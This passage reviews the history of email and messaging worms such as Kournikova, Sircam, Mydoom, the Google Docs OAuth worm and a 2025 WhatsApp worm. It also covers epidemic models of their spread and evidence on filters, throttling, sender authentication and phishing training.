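In February 2001, nine months after ILOVEYOU, another worm written in Visual Basic Script spread through Outlook. Its attachment appeared to be a picture of the tennis player Anna Kournikova, but the file name ended in .jpg.vbs, the same disguise as ILOVEYOU's. The message again came from someone the recipient knew and relied on curiosity. According to CERT/CC's *CERT Advisory CA-2001-03 VBS/OnTheFly (Anna Kournikova) Malicious Code* (2001), more than 100 sites had reported the worm by 7 p.m. on 12 February, compared with more than 650 for ILOVEYOU over four days.

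Sircam, which appeared in July 2001, had a more convincing lure. The worm took a file from the infected computer's disk, added its own code and emailed the result, using the file's name for both the attachment and the subject line. *Virus Advisory* (2001), a notice from the first week of the outbreak, gives the main text as "I send you this file in order to have your advice", with variants such as a file that the recipient had supposedly asked for. Requests for comments on a document are common in office email, and because the document really was the sender's, its name could well mean something to the recipient. The subject line also varied between infected computers, so warning people to delete messages with a particular subject, which had worked for ILOVEYOU, was useless against Sircam. The rest of the text hardly varied, though, and its English was odd enough to put some people off.

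CERT/CC (2001) had received reports of Sircam from over 300 sites by the morning of 25 July, a week after an antivirus company first announced it. The worm wrote in Spanish as well as English, so more people might find the message normal. It also searched the disk for addresses outside the address book, so it reached people who did not know the sender. *FBI hit with Sircam virus that distributes files on your HD* (McCullagh, 2001) reported that the public feedback addresses at Wired News had received about 150 megabytes of mail in less than two days, most of it from Sircam. Each Sircam message contained somebody's file, sent without the owner's knowledge.

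Sobig.F, which spread in August 2003, took two addresses from the infected computer and used one as the recipient and the other as the forged sender. Two addresses from the same disk often belong to people who know each other, so the recipient might still see a familiar name. But the worm had no way to choose such pairs, and in many messages the name would have meant nothing to the recipient. Forgery also helped the worm's author because a recipient who complained to the apparent sender reached someone whose computer was clean, and the infected person heard nothing. The Indiana experiment caused the same confusion on a small scale when some of the students whose addresses the researchers had forged heard from their friends and thought they had a virus.

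Mydoom followed in January 2004. Many of its messages imitated the automatic notices that mail servers send when a delivery fails, with an attachment that supposedly held the original message. Recipients didn't need to recognize the sender, because people expect such notices to come from unfamiliar machines. They also had a practical reason to open the attachment, since they would want to know which of their messages had not been delivered. CISA's *MyDoom.B Virus* (2004) described a second version that could also stop a computer from updating its antivirus software. It listed people who read email on Windows and users of file-sharing services among those exposed.

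### Permission screens, stolen conversations and WhatsApp

On 3 May 2017, many Gmail users received what looked like an invitation from one of their contacts to open a shared Google document. The link took them to a page that asked them to give "Google Docs" access to their mail and contacts. Zdrnja (2017), in *OAUTH phishing against Google Docs*, explained the same day that this was a genuine Google page. People use it to give outside applications access to their accounts without sharing their passwords. The attacker had registered an application under the name "Google Docs", and users could discover this only by clicking the name to see who had made it. When someone pressed "Allow", the attacker's application gained access to their account and sent the same invitation to their contacts.

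This worm's messages came from senders people knew, were of a kind they expected, and led to a familiar screen on Google's own website. Checking the web address would have protected the Indiana students, but it didn't help here. The timing also made it worse for some people. A college staff member commented under Zdrnja's article that it was exam week, when many people there received documents this way.

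Google's *Protecting You Against Phishing* (2017) said that the campaign affected fewer than 0.1% of its users and that the company ended it within an hour. Business Insider's *Google says the fake Google Doc worm that went viral* calculated that this could mean as many as a million people, since at least a billion used Gmail each month. Google did not explain what it counted as affected, but even a few hundred thousand accounts in that time would be a very fast spread.

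Emotet, which criminals used for several years to install other malicious programs, copied email threads from infected computers, and its operators sent replies within them. Recipients saw a familiar subject line, a correspondent's name and their own earlier words quoted, along with a new attachment or link. The reply often came from another hijacked account, so the address did not match the name, but few people check the address in the middle of a conversation. Ho and colleagues had warned in 2019 that attackers might begin to use the old mail in hijacked accounts. Emotet's operators could do this without reading the mail, and before language models could write such messages on request.

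The most recent of these worms spread through WhatsApp in Brazil from 29 September 2025. Trend Micro's *Self-Propagating Malware Spreading Via WhatsApp, Targets Brazilian Users* (2025) describes a message sent from a friend's or colleague's account with a compressed file whose name made it look like a receipt, a budget or something from a health app. The message asked the recipient, in Portuguese, to download the file on a PC and open it. If WhatsApp was open in the victim's browser, the program sent the same file to all the victim's contacts and groups. It was also designed to steal from users of Brazilian banks.

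The instruction to use a PC was necessary because the program ran only on Windows and most people read WhatsApp on a phone. The message presented the requirement as a limitation of the document. According to Kaspersky's *Maverick*, it also told Chrome users to choose "keep file" and said this was because the file was compressed. Chrome warns about some downloads, so victims had an innocent explanation before they saw any warning.

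Three security companies measured the worm's reach in different ways. Trend Micro had detected 477 cases by early October, 457 of them in Brazil. Sophos' *WhatsApp Worm Targets Brazilian Banking Customers* reported the first stage of the attack on more than 1,000 computers at over 400 customers. Kaspersky blocked 62,000 attempted infections in Brazil in the first ten days of October. Each company sees only its own customers, so the true total is unknown. Only five of the infections Sophos found included the tool that probably controlled victims' WhatsApp sessions, so many people who opened the file may never have passed it on, either because security software stopped the later stages or because the attackers' server withheld them.

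At least one other group had the same idea. Cowie's *WhatsApp compromise leads to Astaroth deployment* describes a separate worm-like campaign against WhatsApp users in Brazil. Sophos first observed it on 24 September, five days before the other campaign began.

### Why one outbreak did not prepare people for the next

These worms suggest that people who learned to distrust one lure did not become equally wary of the next. The earliest cases show this most clearly because the worms were so similar. ILOVEYOU received more publicity than any earlier worm, yet nine months later people opened a similar script that promised a picture of Anna Kournikova. Three months after that, in May 2001, another script spread quickly under the subject "FW: Homepage". Olavsrud (2001), in *Porn VBS Worm Recalls Visions of Anna Kournikova*, noted its many similarities to the Kournikova worm and wrote that many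 companies still had not learned to filter such attachments.

The evidence that people failed to learn from earlier outbreaks is suggestive at best. Nobody followed the same people from one outbreak to the next, so those who opened the Kournikova picture may not have been those who opened the love letter. Millions of people were using email for the first time in those years. A worm can also spread widely even if most recipients delete it, as most seem to have done with ILOVEYOU. Worms that failed because people had become careful left little trace, so any list of famous outbreaks makes the public look slower to learn than it was. The West Point exercise is better evidence, since Ferguson knew that the first-year cadets had recently had lessons about malicious email.

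The advice people received may also have been too narrow. A warning about love letters does not cover an email about a tennis player, and one about attachments does not cover a permission page on Google's own site. One reader told Zdrnja in 2017 that people trusted Google Docs as they had trusted attachments before ILOVEYOU. Ferguson wrote that exercises like his should teach students about links and attachments that look suspicious or come from people they do not know. This advice is sensible against strangers, but it would not have stopped ILOVEYOU, which came from people the recipients knew, and it may make people less careful when they recognise the sender's name.

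After the phishing experiment at Indiana University, the university warned its students that phishing could come from anyone, including friends with university addresses. Sophos gave employers similar advice about the WhatsApp worm in 2025. This advice is hard to follow for long, because almost every message from a friend or colleague is genuine, and checking each one would take people far more time than they would lose to the occasional worm.

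## How the opening rate and the address book determine spread

An outbreak dies out once the opening rate, the probability that a person who receives a copy of the worm runs it, is low enough. Advice and training cannot reduce this rate to zero, but they don't need to. How low the rate must be depends on how many people each infected computer emails the worm to and who those people are.

### The simplest model

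The reproduction number is the average number of new infections that one infection causes. Above 1 an outbreak can grow, and below 1 it dies out. For an email worm that has just begun to spread, the reproduction number R is

R = k × p

where k is the number of copies each infected computer sends and p is the opening rate.

Suppose k is 50, the number of address book entries that Melissa used. An opening rate of 10% gives R = 5. The first victim infects five people, those five infect 25, and the sixth generation has 15,625 (5^6) new infections. An opening rate of 1% gives R = 0.5. Each generation is half the size of the one before, and the outbreak dies out after an average of one infection beyond the first victim.

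A worm keeps spreading when the opening rate p is above 1/k, where k is the number of contacts it mails from each infected computer. That threshold is 2% for 50 contacts and 0.5% for 200. A worm that mails every entry in the address book, as ILOVEYOU did, can therefore keep spreading at a lower opening rate than one that stops at 50.

R is an average, so a worm can still die out by chance when R is above 1. If the first victims send m copies, the probability that nobody opens any of them is (1 − p)^m, as Zou, Towsley and Gong (2007) note in *Modeling and Simulation Study of the Propagation and Defense of Internet Email Worm*. With 50 copies and an opening rate of 4%, R is 2, but the worm dies at the first step 13% of the time. At an opening rate of 10%, this happens about once in 200 attempts.

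Computer Economics' estimates of how many people received and opened ILOVEYOU cannot show how high R was at the start. They give about 25 recipients per victim and an opening rate of 4%, which multiply to 1, but any pair of totals would give the same answer because the number of victims cancels out. Almost every victim in a finished outbreak caught the worm from an earlier victim, so the average R over the whole outbreak is always close to 1. R must have been well above 1 in the first hours and below 1 by the end.

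### Several copies to one person

The formula assumes each copy goes to a different person. In an office, many copies go to the same people, because colleagues have each other's addresses. If someone decides independently whether to open each copy, the probability of opening at least one of m copies is 1 − (1 − p)^m. At an opening rate of 10%, a person who receives ten copies has a 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, chance of opening at least one.

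Someone who receives several copies is more likely to be infected, but each extra copy is less likely to cause a new infection. Ten copies cause one infection on average if they go to ten people, but 0.65 if they all go to one person. Overlapping address books therefore slow a worm down, even though fewer people escape infection in the end.

The effect on the final total can be large. In a population where anyone can infect anyone else, the share γ that a large outbreak eventually infects satisfies γ = 1 − e^(−γR) (Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié, 2006, *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*). That share is 58% when R is 1.5, 80% when R is 2 and over 99% when R is 5. In the example with 50 contacts, an opening rate of 10% makes R 5, so a large outbreak would infect nearly everyone, even though each person would ignore nine in ten of the roughly 50 copies they received.

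ILOVEYOU fell far short of this, partly because organisations disconnected their email and partly because people do not decide afresh about each copy. Someone who deletes one love letter will probably delete the next nine, and receiving ten identical letters is itself suspicious. The 65% is therefore too high for a worm with a fixed message, but more realistic for one with varying subject lines, such as Sircam.

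Unlike ILOVEYOU, some later worms were designed to send repeat emails. Sircam sent a new batch whenever a user opened another copy, and Mydoom ran again each time Windows started. *Modeling and Analysis on the Propagation Dynamics of Modern Email Malware* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2014) simulated these differences on a network of a million users. A worm that mailed again at each restart led one that mailed once by at most about 40,000 infections. The simulation assumed that every message had a different theme, so a worm with one fixed message would gain less from resending.

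### One university's address books

Real address books vary enormously in size, so a single value of k is misleading. Draief and colleagues point out that the reproduction number is hard to apply when it could differ for every person in the network. One of their examples is a star, in which one person at the centre is linked to everyone else and the others are linked only to that person. Suppose there are 10,000 people around the centre and the opening rate is 0.5%. A worm that starts at the centre infects about 50 people and stops. One that starts anywhere else usually infects nobody, because the person at the centre has only a 1 in 200 chance of opening the single copy they receive.

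They also proved a more general rule for networks in which links run both ways. It replaces k with the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 for every other pair. If the opening rate multiplied by this eigenvalue is below 1, a worm that starts with a few people reaches only a tiny share of a large network. When everyone has exactly k contacts, the eigenvalue is k and the rule reduces to the simple formula. A value above 1 does not guarantee a large outbreak. For example, in a ring where each person knows only two neighbours, the outbreak ends once one person on each side doesn't open the email.

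Newman, Forrest and Balthrop (2002), in *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses*, built a network from address books on a university computer system with 27,841 users. They kept the 16,881 users who had read their email in the previous 90 days. A link runs from one user to another if the first user's address book lists the second, and the researchers left out links to people outside the university. The network had 57,029 links, a mean of 3.38 per user. But the researchers could find address books for only 4,581 users, and those books listed 12.45 other users on average.

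They then assumed the worst case, in which every recipient runs every copy and nobody has protection. A large outbreak would infect between 9,108 and 9,132 users, or about 54%. The rest would escape because no chain of address books led to them from the main group. Many infected users would pass nothing on because they had no address book.

### Why worms find large address books

The data from Newman and colleagues allow an estimate of the opening rate below which large outbreaks become impossible, although the team did not calculate it. The threshold is far below the 1/3.38, or about 30%, that the simple formula gives for a mean of 3.38 links, because worms are more likely to reach people who are listed in more address books. Someone listed in 40 address books is 40 times as likely to receive a given copy as someone listed in one.

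At this university, the people listed in many address books also tended to have large ones (correlation 0.53). Newman and colleagues attributed the pattern of links to social ties, since people who correspond will often save each other's addresses. A secretary who writes to a whole department, for example, probably appears in most of its address books. If one user listed another, there was a 23% chance that the second also listed the first, compared with less than 0.1% in a random network.

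An office of 100 people might have ten who each list 50 colleagues and appear in 50 address books, while the other 90 each list two and appear in two. Nearly three quarters of all the links lead to the ten well-connected people, so the person at the end of a link has about 37 contacts on average, and the threshold is below 3%. The mean across the office is only 6.8 contacts, which would suggest a threshold of about 15%.

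Schwartz, Cohen and colleagues (2002) derived the general formula in *Percolation in Directed Scale-Free Networks*. They asked how many members a network can lose at random before it falls apart. A person who would delete the worm is like a lost member, so the same formula gives the threshold for the opening rate:

threshold = ⟨k⟩ / ⟨jk⟩

Here k is the number of people someone lists, j is the number of people who list them, and angle brackets mark an average over everyone. If j and k are unrelated, the formula reduces to the simple threshold, 1/⟨k⟩.

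We can calculate ⟨jk⟩ for the university from another figure that Newman and colleagues reported. They gave the chance that a link in a random network would have a link back as ⟨jk⟩ / (n⟨k⟩), where n is the number of users. For the university's 16,881 users, this came to 0.000949. Multiplying by n gives ⟨jk⟩ / ⟨k⟩ = 16. The person at the end of a typical link therefore listed about 16 other users, nearly five times the mean, which lowers the threshold from about 30% to about 6%.

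This 6% threshold is calculated from published figures, not measured, and the calculation assumes that the network is random apart from the relationship between j and k. Two people listed by the same user were much more likely than chance to be linked themselves, so more copies would go to the same people and the true threshold would be higher. Other features lower the threshold. *Generalized percolation in random directed networks*, a theoretical study, found that two-way links make large outbreaks easier. The university's users also had many outside contacts, and the researchers probably missed some address books. By this calculation, the university's internal links alone would not quite have sustained an outbreak at the rough 4% estimated for ILOVEYOU, but the outside contacts could have made up the difference.

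The effect also occurs outside email. Schwartz and colleagues found that pages on the University of Notre Dame's website had 4.6 links on average, which would give a threshold of 22% if incoming and outgoing links were unrelated. Using the measured relationship between the two, they estimated a threshold of about 2%. Tanimoto (2011) showed in *Epidemic thresholds in directed complex networks* that the threshold can approach zero in scale-free networks, where a few members have very many links. The university's address books were less unequal, so a low enough opening rate would still have stopped a worm there.

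### How checking email sets the pace

An email worm cannot spread from a new recipient until that person reads the message. If R is 5 and people check their mail every hour, the sixth generation appears after about six hours, compared with six days if they check once a day.

Zou and colleagues built a simulation around how often people check their email and how likely they are to open a worm's attachment. Its 100,000 users had an average of eight contacts each, ranging from three to 1,833. They chose such an unequal network after examining more than 800,000 Yahoo email groups, which had from four to over 100,000 members. Group size matters because one mailing-list address in an address book can let a worm reach everyone on the list. They also made every contact mutual, reasoning that people usually have the addresses of those who have theirs.

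Each simulated user had their own average time between email checks, centred on 40 time steps, and their own probability of opening a copy of the worm, centred on 50%. The worm started with two infected users. When users checked their mail, they read everything new and decided separately whether to open each copy of the worm. Anyone who opened one immediately sent copies to all their contacts. Zou and colleagues ignored delivery time because it is usually much shorter than the wait until someone reads the email.

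A time step could represent a minute or an hour. If everyone took twice as long to check their mail, the outbreak would take twice as long but infect about as many people. The opening rate, p, has more influence on how many people the worm reaches. If the worm mails only once from each victim, a user with m contacts receives at most m copies and has at least a (1 − p)^m chance of escaping. For someone with three contacts, that chance is at least 12.5% at an opening rate of 50% and at least 72.9% at 10%. A higher opening rate also speeds up the outbreak, since each generation is larger.

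The simulated outbreaks differed mostly at the beginning and followed similar courses once the worm had infected about 5% of users. An outbreak that began with the two best-connected users spread faster at first than one that began with the two least connected, though the difference was smaller when users had 20 contacts on average instead of eight.

The worm also spread faster on the unequal network than on two networks with the same average number of contacts distributed more evenly. It tended to infect the best-connected users early, and they then sent out very large batches of infected emails. When Zou and colleagues made the network even more unequal, the worm started faster but finished more slowly, because more users had only one or two contacts who could pass it to them.

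The worm also spread faster when users' checking times varied, even when the average stayed the same. Users who checked their mail quickly passed the worm through several generations while others left theirs unread.

These results are more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting a real outbreak. Zou and colleagues chose the 50% opening rate as a general case, but it is far above the 4% estimated for ILOVEYOU. They had no detailed record of a worldwide email worm to check the simulation against. They also assumed that nobody gained protection during the outbreak, but many organisations did within hours in May 2000.

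### Why standard equations predict faster spread

Researchers often describe epidemics with equations that track how the infected share of a population changes over time. The simplest equations assume that any infected computer can reach any other. That assumption works well for a worm that attacks random internet addresses, but an email worm can only move from a person to their contacts. More detailed equations allow for people with different numbers of contacts, but Zou and colleagues found that these still overestimated how fast email worms spread.

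The remaining error arises because infected people cluster together, each having caught the worm from a neighbour, while the equations treat them as evenly scattered through the network. Zou and colleagues illustrated this with a grid in which everyone has four neighbours. If one infected person infects three of them, the four victims have 16 link ends between them. Six of these belong to the three links that join the victims to each other, and the other ten lead to healthy people. Equations that count all 16 overestimate the worm's opportunities to spread by 60%.

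An improved version subtracts one link for each infected person, since the link through which someone caught the worm can't infect anyone new. This gives 12 on the grid, still 20% too many, because the first victim has used up three links and the equations subtract only one. Wen and colleagues later cited 20% as a proven overestimate for a model of this kind, but that figure matches the grid example, and the error varies with the network and where the outbreak starts.

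Zou and colleagues compared both sets of equations with 1,000 simulated outbreaks on each of three kinds of network. On all three, the equations predicted faster spread than the average simulated outbreak. The simple formula R = k × p also overestimates spread after the first few generations. The 15,625 infections in the earlier example assume that 50 new contacts are always available, so the figure is an upper estimate when address books overlap.

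### People who leave their mail unread

Slow readers matter most after an outbreak has peaked. *Impact of non-Poisson activity patterns on spreading processes* (Vazquez, Rácz and colleagues, 2008) analyzed 39 million emails from 1.7 million users of a commercial provider and a smaller set from a university. Standard models assume that people act at random times but at a steady average rate, which makes very long gaps extremely rare. The users in the study sent emails in bursts separated by long silences. The average gap at the commercial provider was 4.9 days, but gaps of several months were much more common than those models predict.

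Vazquez and colleagues used the wait until a person's next outgoing email to estimate when that person would open a worm. Their model predicted that new infections would take about nine months to fall to 37% of their earlier level, compared with a few days in standard models. In reports collected by the trade publication Virus Bulletin, the same decline took about 13 months for both ILOVEYOU and Melissa.

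The agreement is impressive, though unread mail may not be the whole explanation. The copies that ILOVEYOU left on shared drives could also have caused infections months later. Vazquez and colleagues argued that people who delete the worm or have antivirus software would not change how slowly infections fade. But they assumed these people were protected from the start, and many ILOVEYOU victims and recipients got protection only after the outbreak began.

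The review *Temporal Networks* (2011) describes an experiment by Iribarren and Moro in which 31,183 people deliberately forwarded recommendations for a newsletter by email. These recommendations also spread more slowly than standard models predict.

Zou and colleagues found that variation in how often people check their email speeds up an outbreak, while Vazquez and colleagues found that it prolongs one. Both can be true, because people who check constantly spread the worm in the first hours, and people who return after months keep the last infections going. This would fit ILOVEYOU, since reports of new cases slowed sharply after the first day but continued for more than a year.

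### Protecting the best-connected people

If a few people send most of the copies, protecting them should do more than protecting the same number of people chosen at random. Newman and colleagues tested this on the university's network by removing users and measuring the largest outbreak still possible. Removing users at random, which they compared to the ordinary use of antivirus software, reduced the outbreak's size very slowly. When they removed the users with the largest address books first, the size fell sharply and became negligible once about 10% of users were gone.

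The poor result for random protection depends heavily on the assumption that everyone opens every copy. Under that assumption, R is about 16, as calculated above, and random protection would have to cover about 94% of users to bring it below 1. At an opening rate of 10%, R is 1.6, and protecting about 38% of users at random would be enough. Random protection and greater caution therefore each reduce how much of the other an organisation needs.

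Targeted protection also has practical limits, since 10% of this network is about 1,700 people, more than a third of those with address books. In *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses* (2004), Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues said that even 10% was probably too many for the strategy to work. Three of the paper's four authors had written the more hopeful paper two years earlier.

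Balthrop and colleagues also examined a worm that follows email traffic instead of address books. Some worms, including Klez, found addresses in other files on the disk, so they could reach people the victim had recently exchanged mail with. Using four months of email from a large corporate department, the researchers calculated that about 87% of users would need protection. The best-connected people matter less in such a network, probably because so many others have enough links to keep the worm spreading.

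In *Scale-free topology of e-mail networks* (2002), Ebel, Mielsch and Bornholdt were more optimistic about email traffic. They studied 112 days of server records from Kiel University and found that a few addresses had far more links than the rest. They recommended watching those addresses closely, but did not calculate how many would need protection. Their records covered 59,912 addresses but were complete for only 5,165 student accounts. The server must have missed many of the other addresses' links, so the network probably looked more dependent on its best-connected members than it was.

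In the simulation by Zou and colleagues, protecting the best-connected 5% of users slowed the worm considerably on the unequal network. It removed 55.5% of the links, but 97.5% of the remaining users were still connected to one another, so the worm could still reach them by longer routes. Breaking up the network took far more protection:

| Network | Best-connected users who need protection |
|---|---|
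| University address books (Newman and colleagues) | about 10% |
| Simulated network with very unequal numbers of contacts (Zou and colleagues) | about 29% |
| Simulated network with random links (Zou and colleagues) | about 68% |
| Corporate email traffic (Balthrop and colleagues) | about 87% |

These percentages assume that everyone opens the worm, so smaller percentages would be enough at realistic opening rates. But the range makes it hard to plan a defence, because the worm's author decides where the program looks for addresses. If organisations protected the owners of the largest address books, the next worm could search stored mail instead. Balthrop and colleagues therefore preferred to limit how quickly a computer can contact others, which does not require knowing in advance which network a worm will use.

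## What stopped the mass-mailing worms

Large email worms became rare after the mid-2000s, although people went on opening deceptive messages. The most likely main reason is that mail programs and providers began blocking attachments that could run as programs, so a recipient who trusted the message had no program to open. Other defences ended particular outbreaks, slowed them, or arrived too late to explain the decline. In the formula R = k × p, some of these defences reduce k, the number of copies that reach people, and others reduce p, the opening rate. A few change neither and only delay the spread.

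### Filters and renamed copies

The first filters looked for the worm's subject line. CERT/CC published rules for several common mail servers, and its one-line rule for Postfix rejected any message whose subject began with ILOVEYOU. Antivirus companies prepared signatures, short pieces of code or text that a scanner uses to recognise a known program. Most released one within 24 hours, according to Bishop. But more than 400,000 of the infections reported to CERT/CC had happened by the first evening.

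By then people had also begun to change the wording. Every recipient had the worm's readable code, so making a new version took only a text editor. At least two malicious variants appeared by late Thursday, according to Nextgov's *Security sentries late on Love alert*. One had the subject "fwd: Joke", no text and an attachment called Very Funny.vbs. Another told recipients that they had paid about 300 dollars for a Mother's Day present and that the invoice was attached. Mother's Day was ten days away. People opened the file to dispute the charge, and Bishop called the trick "a very successful idea". This version spared JPEG pictures but did more harm to the computer, because it replaced .ini and .bat files, which hold settings and commands for Windows and other programs.

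Bishop wrote that most antivirus updates looked for the original subject line and so missed the "Joke" copies. CERT/CC had warned that its own rules had this weakness. Administrators could search the text of each message instead, but CERT/CC thought busy mail servers might not have the processing power.

The same advisory pointed to a filter for the Exim mail server that avoided this problem by blocking attachments by type, including .vbs and several others that Windows would run. It would have stopped Very Funny.vbs even if no one had seen that version before. Someone who copies a worm can change every word of the lure, but the attachment still has to be a file that the recipient's computer will run.

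Signatures continued to lag behind new worms. *Detecting Viral Propagations Using Email Behavior Profiles*, by Stolfo, Li and colleagues, reports that an effective signature for Sobig.F took several days to arrive in 2003. They were arguing for an alternative to signatures and gave no source for the delay, so the figure may be too high. Even a signature that arrives one day late can't stop the first wave, though it helps clean up afterwards and keep old worms from coming back.

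### Shutting down the mail

Some organisations shut down their email rather than wait for a filter, which kept their servers from passing on any copies of the worm, including renamed ones. A Pentagon source told Nextgov that seven of the nine regional commands of the US military shut down their mail servers as soon as they heard about the worm. The Department of Veterans Affairs closed its email for 24 hours.

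Shutting off email also blocked warnings. The Federal Computer Incident Response Capability, the office responsible for alerting civilian agencies, sent its alerts by email. Many agencies had turned theirs off, including the one that controlled the office's own main server, so the staff used telephones and fax machines instead. Only two of the 20 agencies that Brock's office questioned had first heard of the worm from the response office, partly for this reason and partly because, according to an official at the Department of Transportation, its notice did not appear until after noon.

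The Federal Emergency Management Agency took a less disruptive measure. Its security staff had heard about the worm on Wednesday night and knew that each message was about 15 kilobytes. The first copy arrived at about 8:30 on Thursday morning, and two minutes later they limited all incoming and outgoing messages to 10 kilobytes. Employees could still send each other plain text, and the limit would also have stopped a renamed copy of the same size. But it must have stopped most ordinary attachments too, so the agency could hardly have kept it for long, and a worm small enough to fit within the limit would have got through.

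### The Outlook security update

In June 2000 Microsoft released a security update for Outlook 98 and Outlook 2000. The update stopped people from opening or saving several dozen types of attachments that could run as programs, including .vbs and .exe files. It also made Outlook warn users and ask their permission when another program tried to read the address book or send mail through Outlook. Bishop had suggested something close to this second change a month earlier.

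When Outlook blocked an attachment, recipients could not run it from Outlook even if they were convinced that a colleague had sent them a love letter. The opening rate for blocked file types therefore fell to almost nothing. The address-book warning left the decision to the user, but what the worm was trying to do was harder to disguise. Someone who has just opened a letter has little reason to let it send mail to everyone they know.

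Both changes interfered with legitimate work. People who emailed programs to one another had to compress them first or send them another way. Harmless software that used Outlook, such as programs that copied contacts to a handheld organiser, now set off the warnings.

The update was also optional at first. The Kournikova worm of February 2001 was a .vbs attachment that mailed itself through Outlook, so the update would have blocked the attachment and warned users about the mailing. The worm spread anyway, which suggests that many computers still lacked the update eight months after its release. Microsoft built the restrictions into the next version, Outlook 2002, so its users didn't have to install them separately.

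Later worms got around the address-book warning. Sircam, Sobig and Mydoom each contained their own mail-sending software and collected addresses from files on the disk, so they did not need Outlook. The attachment block was harder to avoid. In 2004 some versions of the Bagle worm arrived inside a password-protected compressed file, which scanners could not look inside. The password was in the message. A victim had to open the file, type the password and then run the program. People did so, but each added step must have reduced the number who finished.

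Mail providers eventually began blocking dangerous attachments on their own servers, which also protects people who never update their software. Gmail refuses messages with executable attachments, even inside ordinary compressed files, and has also blocked JavaScript files since 2017. Large organisations run similar filters. UC San Diego Health, a hospital system with about 23,000 employees, receives about 30 million emails a month, and its filter blocks half of them, according to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025). Even a 99.9% success rate could let through roughly 15,000 potentially malicious messages a month, according to the article. That is less than one per employee, but these figures cover all unwanted mail and do not show how well the filter would stop a worm.

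### Limiting how fast a computer can send

An infected computer contacts many others in a short time, which is rare in normal use. Balthrop and colleagues therefore recommended throttling, a limit on the number of new connections a computer can make in a given period. One of them, Matthew Williamson of HP Laboratories, had developed the idea for network connections. Their example was Nimda, a 2001 worm that tried to infect about 400 new web servers a second. Computers normally contact one new web server a second or less, so ordinary users would hardly notice a limit of one a second. That limit would slow Nimda by a factor of 400, so a spread that took a day would take more than a year.

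Limiting how fast a computer can send mail helps less against email worms, because most of the time between one infection and the next is spent waiting for recipients to check their mail. Sending 200 copies over ten minutes instead of ten seconds would make almost no difference. A useful limit has to stretch the mailing over many hours. If a computer could write to only ten new people an hour, a worm would need 20 hours to reach 200 addresses.

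Even then R stays the same if nobody intervenes, because all 200 copies eventually go out. The delay helps only if something else happens in the meantime, such as a signature arriving or an administrator noticing the 190 copies still waiting to be sent. Balthrop and colleagues likewise expected throttling in general to slow infections but not end them. They also noted that a worm spreads more easily if only some computers have the limit.

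Mail providers today limit how many people an account can write to, mainly to stop spammers. A personal Gmail account can write to about 500 recipients a day, so a worm could often mail everyone in the victim's address book without reaching the limit. To combat worms that sent their own mail, many internet providers in the 2000s stopped home computers from connecting directly to other companies' mail servers. Mail then had to go through the provider's server, where the provider could count and filter it.

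Stolfo and colleagues tried to detect worms by learning how each person normally uses email. Their software recorded how many people a user wrote to each day, how often the user wrote to each correspondent, and which recipients tended to appear together. A worm that mails itself to a whole address book groups people who rarely receive the same message, such as the user's boss, spouse and drinking companions. The researchers tested the software by inserting simulated worm messages into the email archives of 15 volunteers. At best, it caught 99% of the outgoing worm messages while wrongly flagging 0.9% of legitimate emails with attachments.

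At that rate, an organisation that sends 10,000 attachments a day would get about 90 false alarms, which may be more than its staff would investigate. The software did worse against a worm that sent one copy every five days, catching about 60% of outgoing copies. But a worm that slow would need more than eight months to reach 50 addresses, and antivirus companies would have a signature for it long before then. The method therefore works best against fast worms, against which signatures are least effective. The experiment had fifteen volunteers, too few to show how the method would perform across a large company, and it did not involve a real outbreak.

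### Checking the sender's domain

Email was designed without a check on the sender's address, so Sobig.F could forge it. Three standards now provide a partial check by verifying the domain, the part of the address after the @ sign. With SPF, the domain's owner publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server adds a digital signature, which the receiving server verifies with a key that the owner publishes. DMARC links these checks to the address that the recipient sees and lets the owner ask other servers to quarantine or reject messages that fail.

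A strict DMARC policy could have exposed many of Sobig.F's forgeries and the forged student addresses in the Indiana experiment. It would not have stopped ILOVEYOU or phishing from a hijacked account. The three checks verify only the sending domain, so a message from a real account passes them even if the account's owner didn't mean to send it. An attacker can also pass them by registering a domain that resembles a familiar one and setting up the standards correctly for it.

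Sender authentication also came too late to explain why the large outbreaks ended. SPF became an experimental standard in 2006, two years after Mydoom, and the DMARC specification came out in 2015.

### What training achieves

Training is meant to lower the opening rate. Employers mostly use a yearly course, simulated phishing emails, or both. In a simulation, an employee who clicks the link sees a page of advice. The trials below measured these clicks, so they are only indirect evidence about worms.

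One of the best-controlled trials of phishing training took place at UC San Diego Health in 2023. Grant Ho, who had led the 2019 study of hijacked accounts, reported it with colleagues in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025). The hospital system randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and sent each person one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. In four groups, anyone who clicked saw a training page. The page was either a fixed text or an interactive exercise, and its content was either general or specific to the email. In the fifth group, anyone who clicked saw only an error message.

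The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. Their odds of clicking were 9.5% lower after adjusting for differences between the emails. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the choice of lure mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about the vacation policy. By the eighth month, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

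An improvement of this size would do little to stop a worm. If training cut the opening rate by a tenth, an R of 5 would fall to 4.5. The opening rate would have to fall by 80% to bring R down to 1. Training this weak could end an outbreak only if R were already just above 1.

Ho and colleagues found that more than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and only 24% were completed. People who had completed an interactive exercise were later about 19% less likely to click than others offered the same type of training. They may already have been more careful. Ho and colleagues doubted that this was the whole explanation, because people who completed the fixed text showed no such advantage. But answering questions takes more effort than pressing a button to finish the text, so completing the exercise may be a stronger sign that someone was already careful.

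They also found no relationship between clicking and how recently an employee had taken the yearly course. This comparison, which was not randomised, suggests that the course has no benefit that fades over the year. It can't rule out a small lasting benefit, because nearly all the employees had taken the course at some point.

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, reached a more negative conclusion from a study of 12,511 employees at an American financial technology company. The company gave one group video lectures and another both lectures and interactive exercises, and left a third group untrained until the study ended. Each person then received one simulated phishing email. Of the trained employees, 10.5% clicked, compared with 9.8% of the untrained ones, a difference that chance could easily explain.

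The title overstates these results. The untrained group had only 462 people because regulations required the company to train most of its staff. The margin of error on the difference is therefore nearly three percentage points, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit as large as the one at UC San Diego Health. Rozema and Davis did find signs that training reduced clicks on the most convincing emails by about nine percentage points, but they treated the overall pattern as not significant, and the estimate is based on fewer than 200 untrained people.

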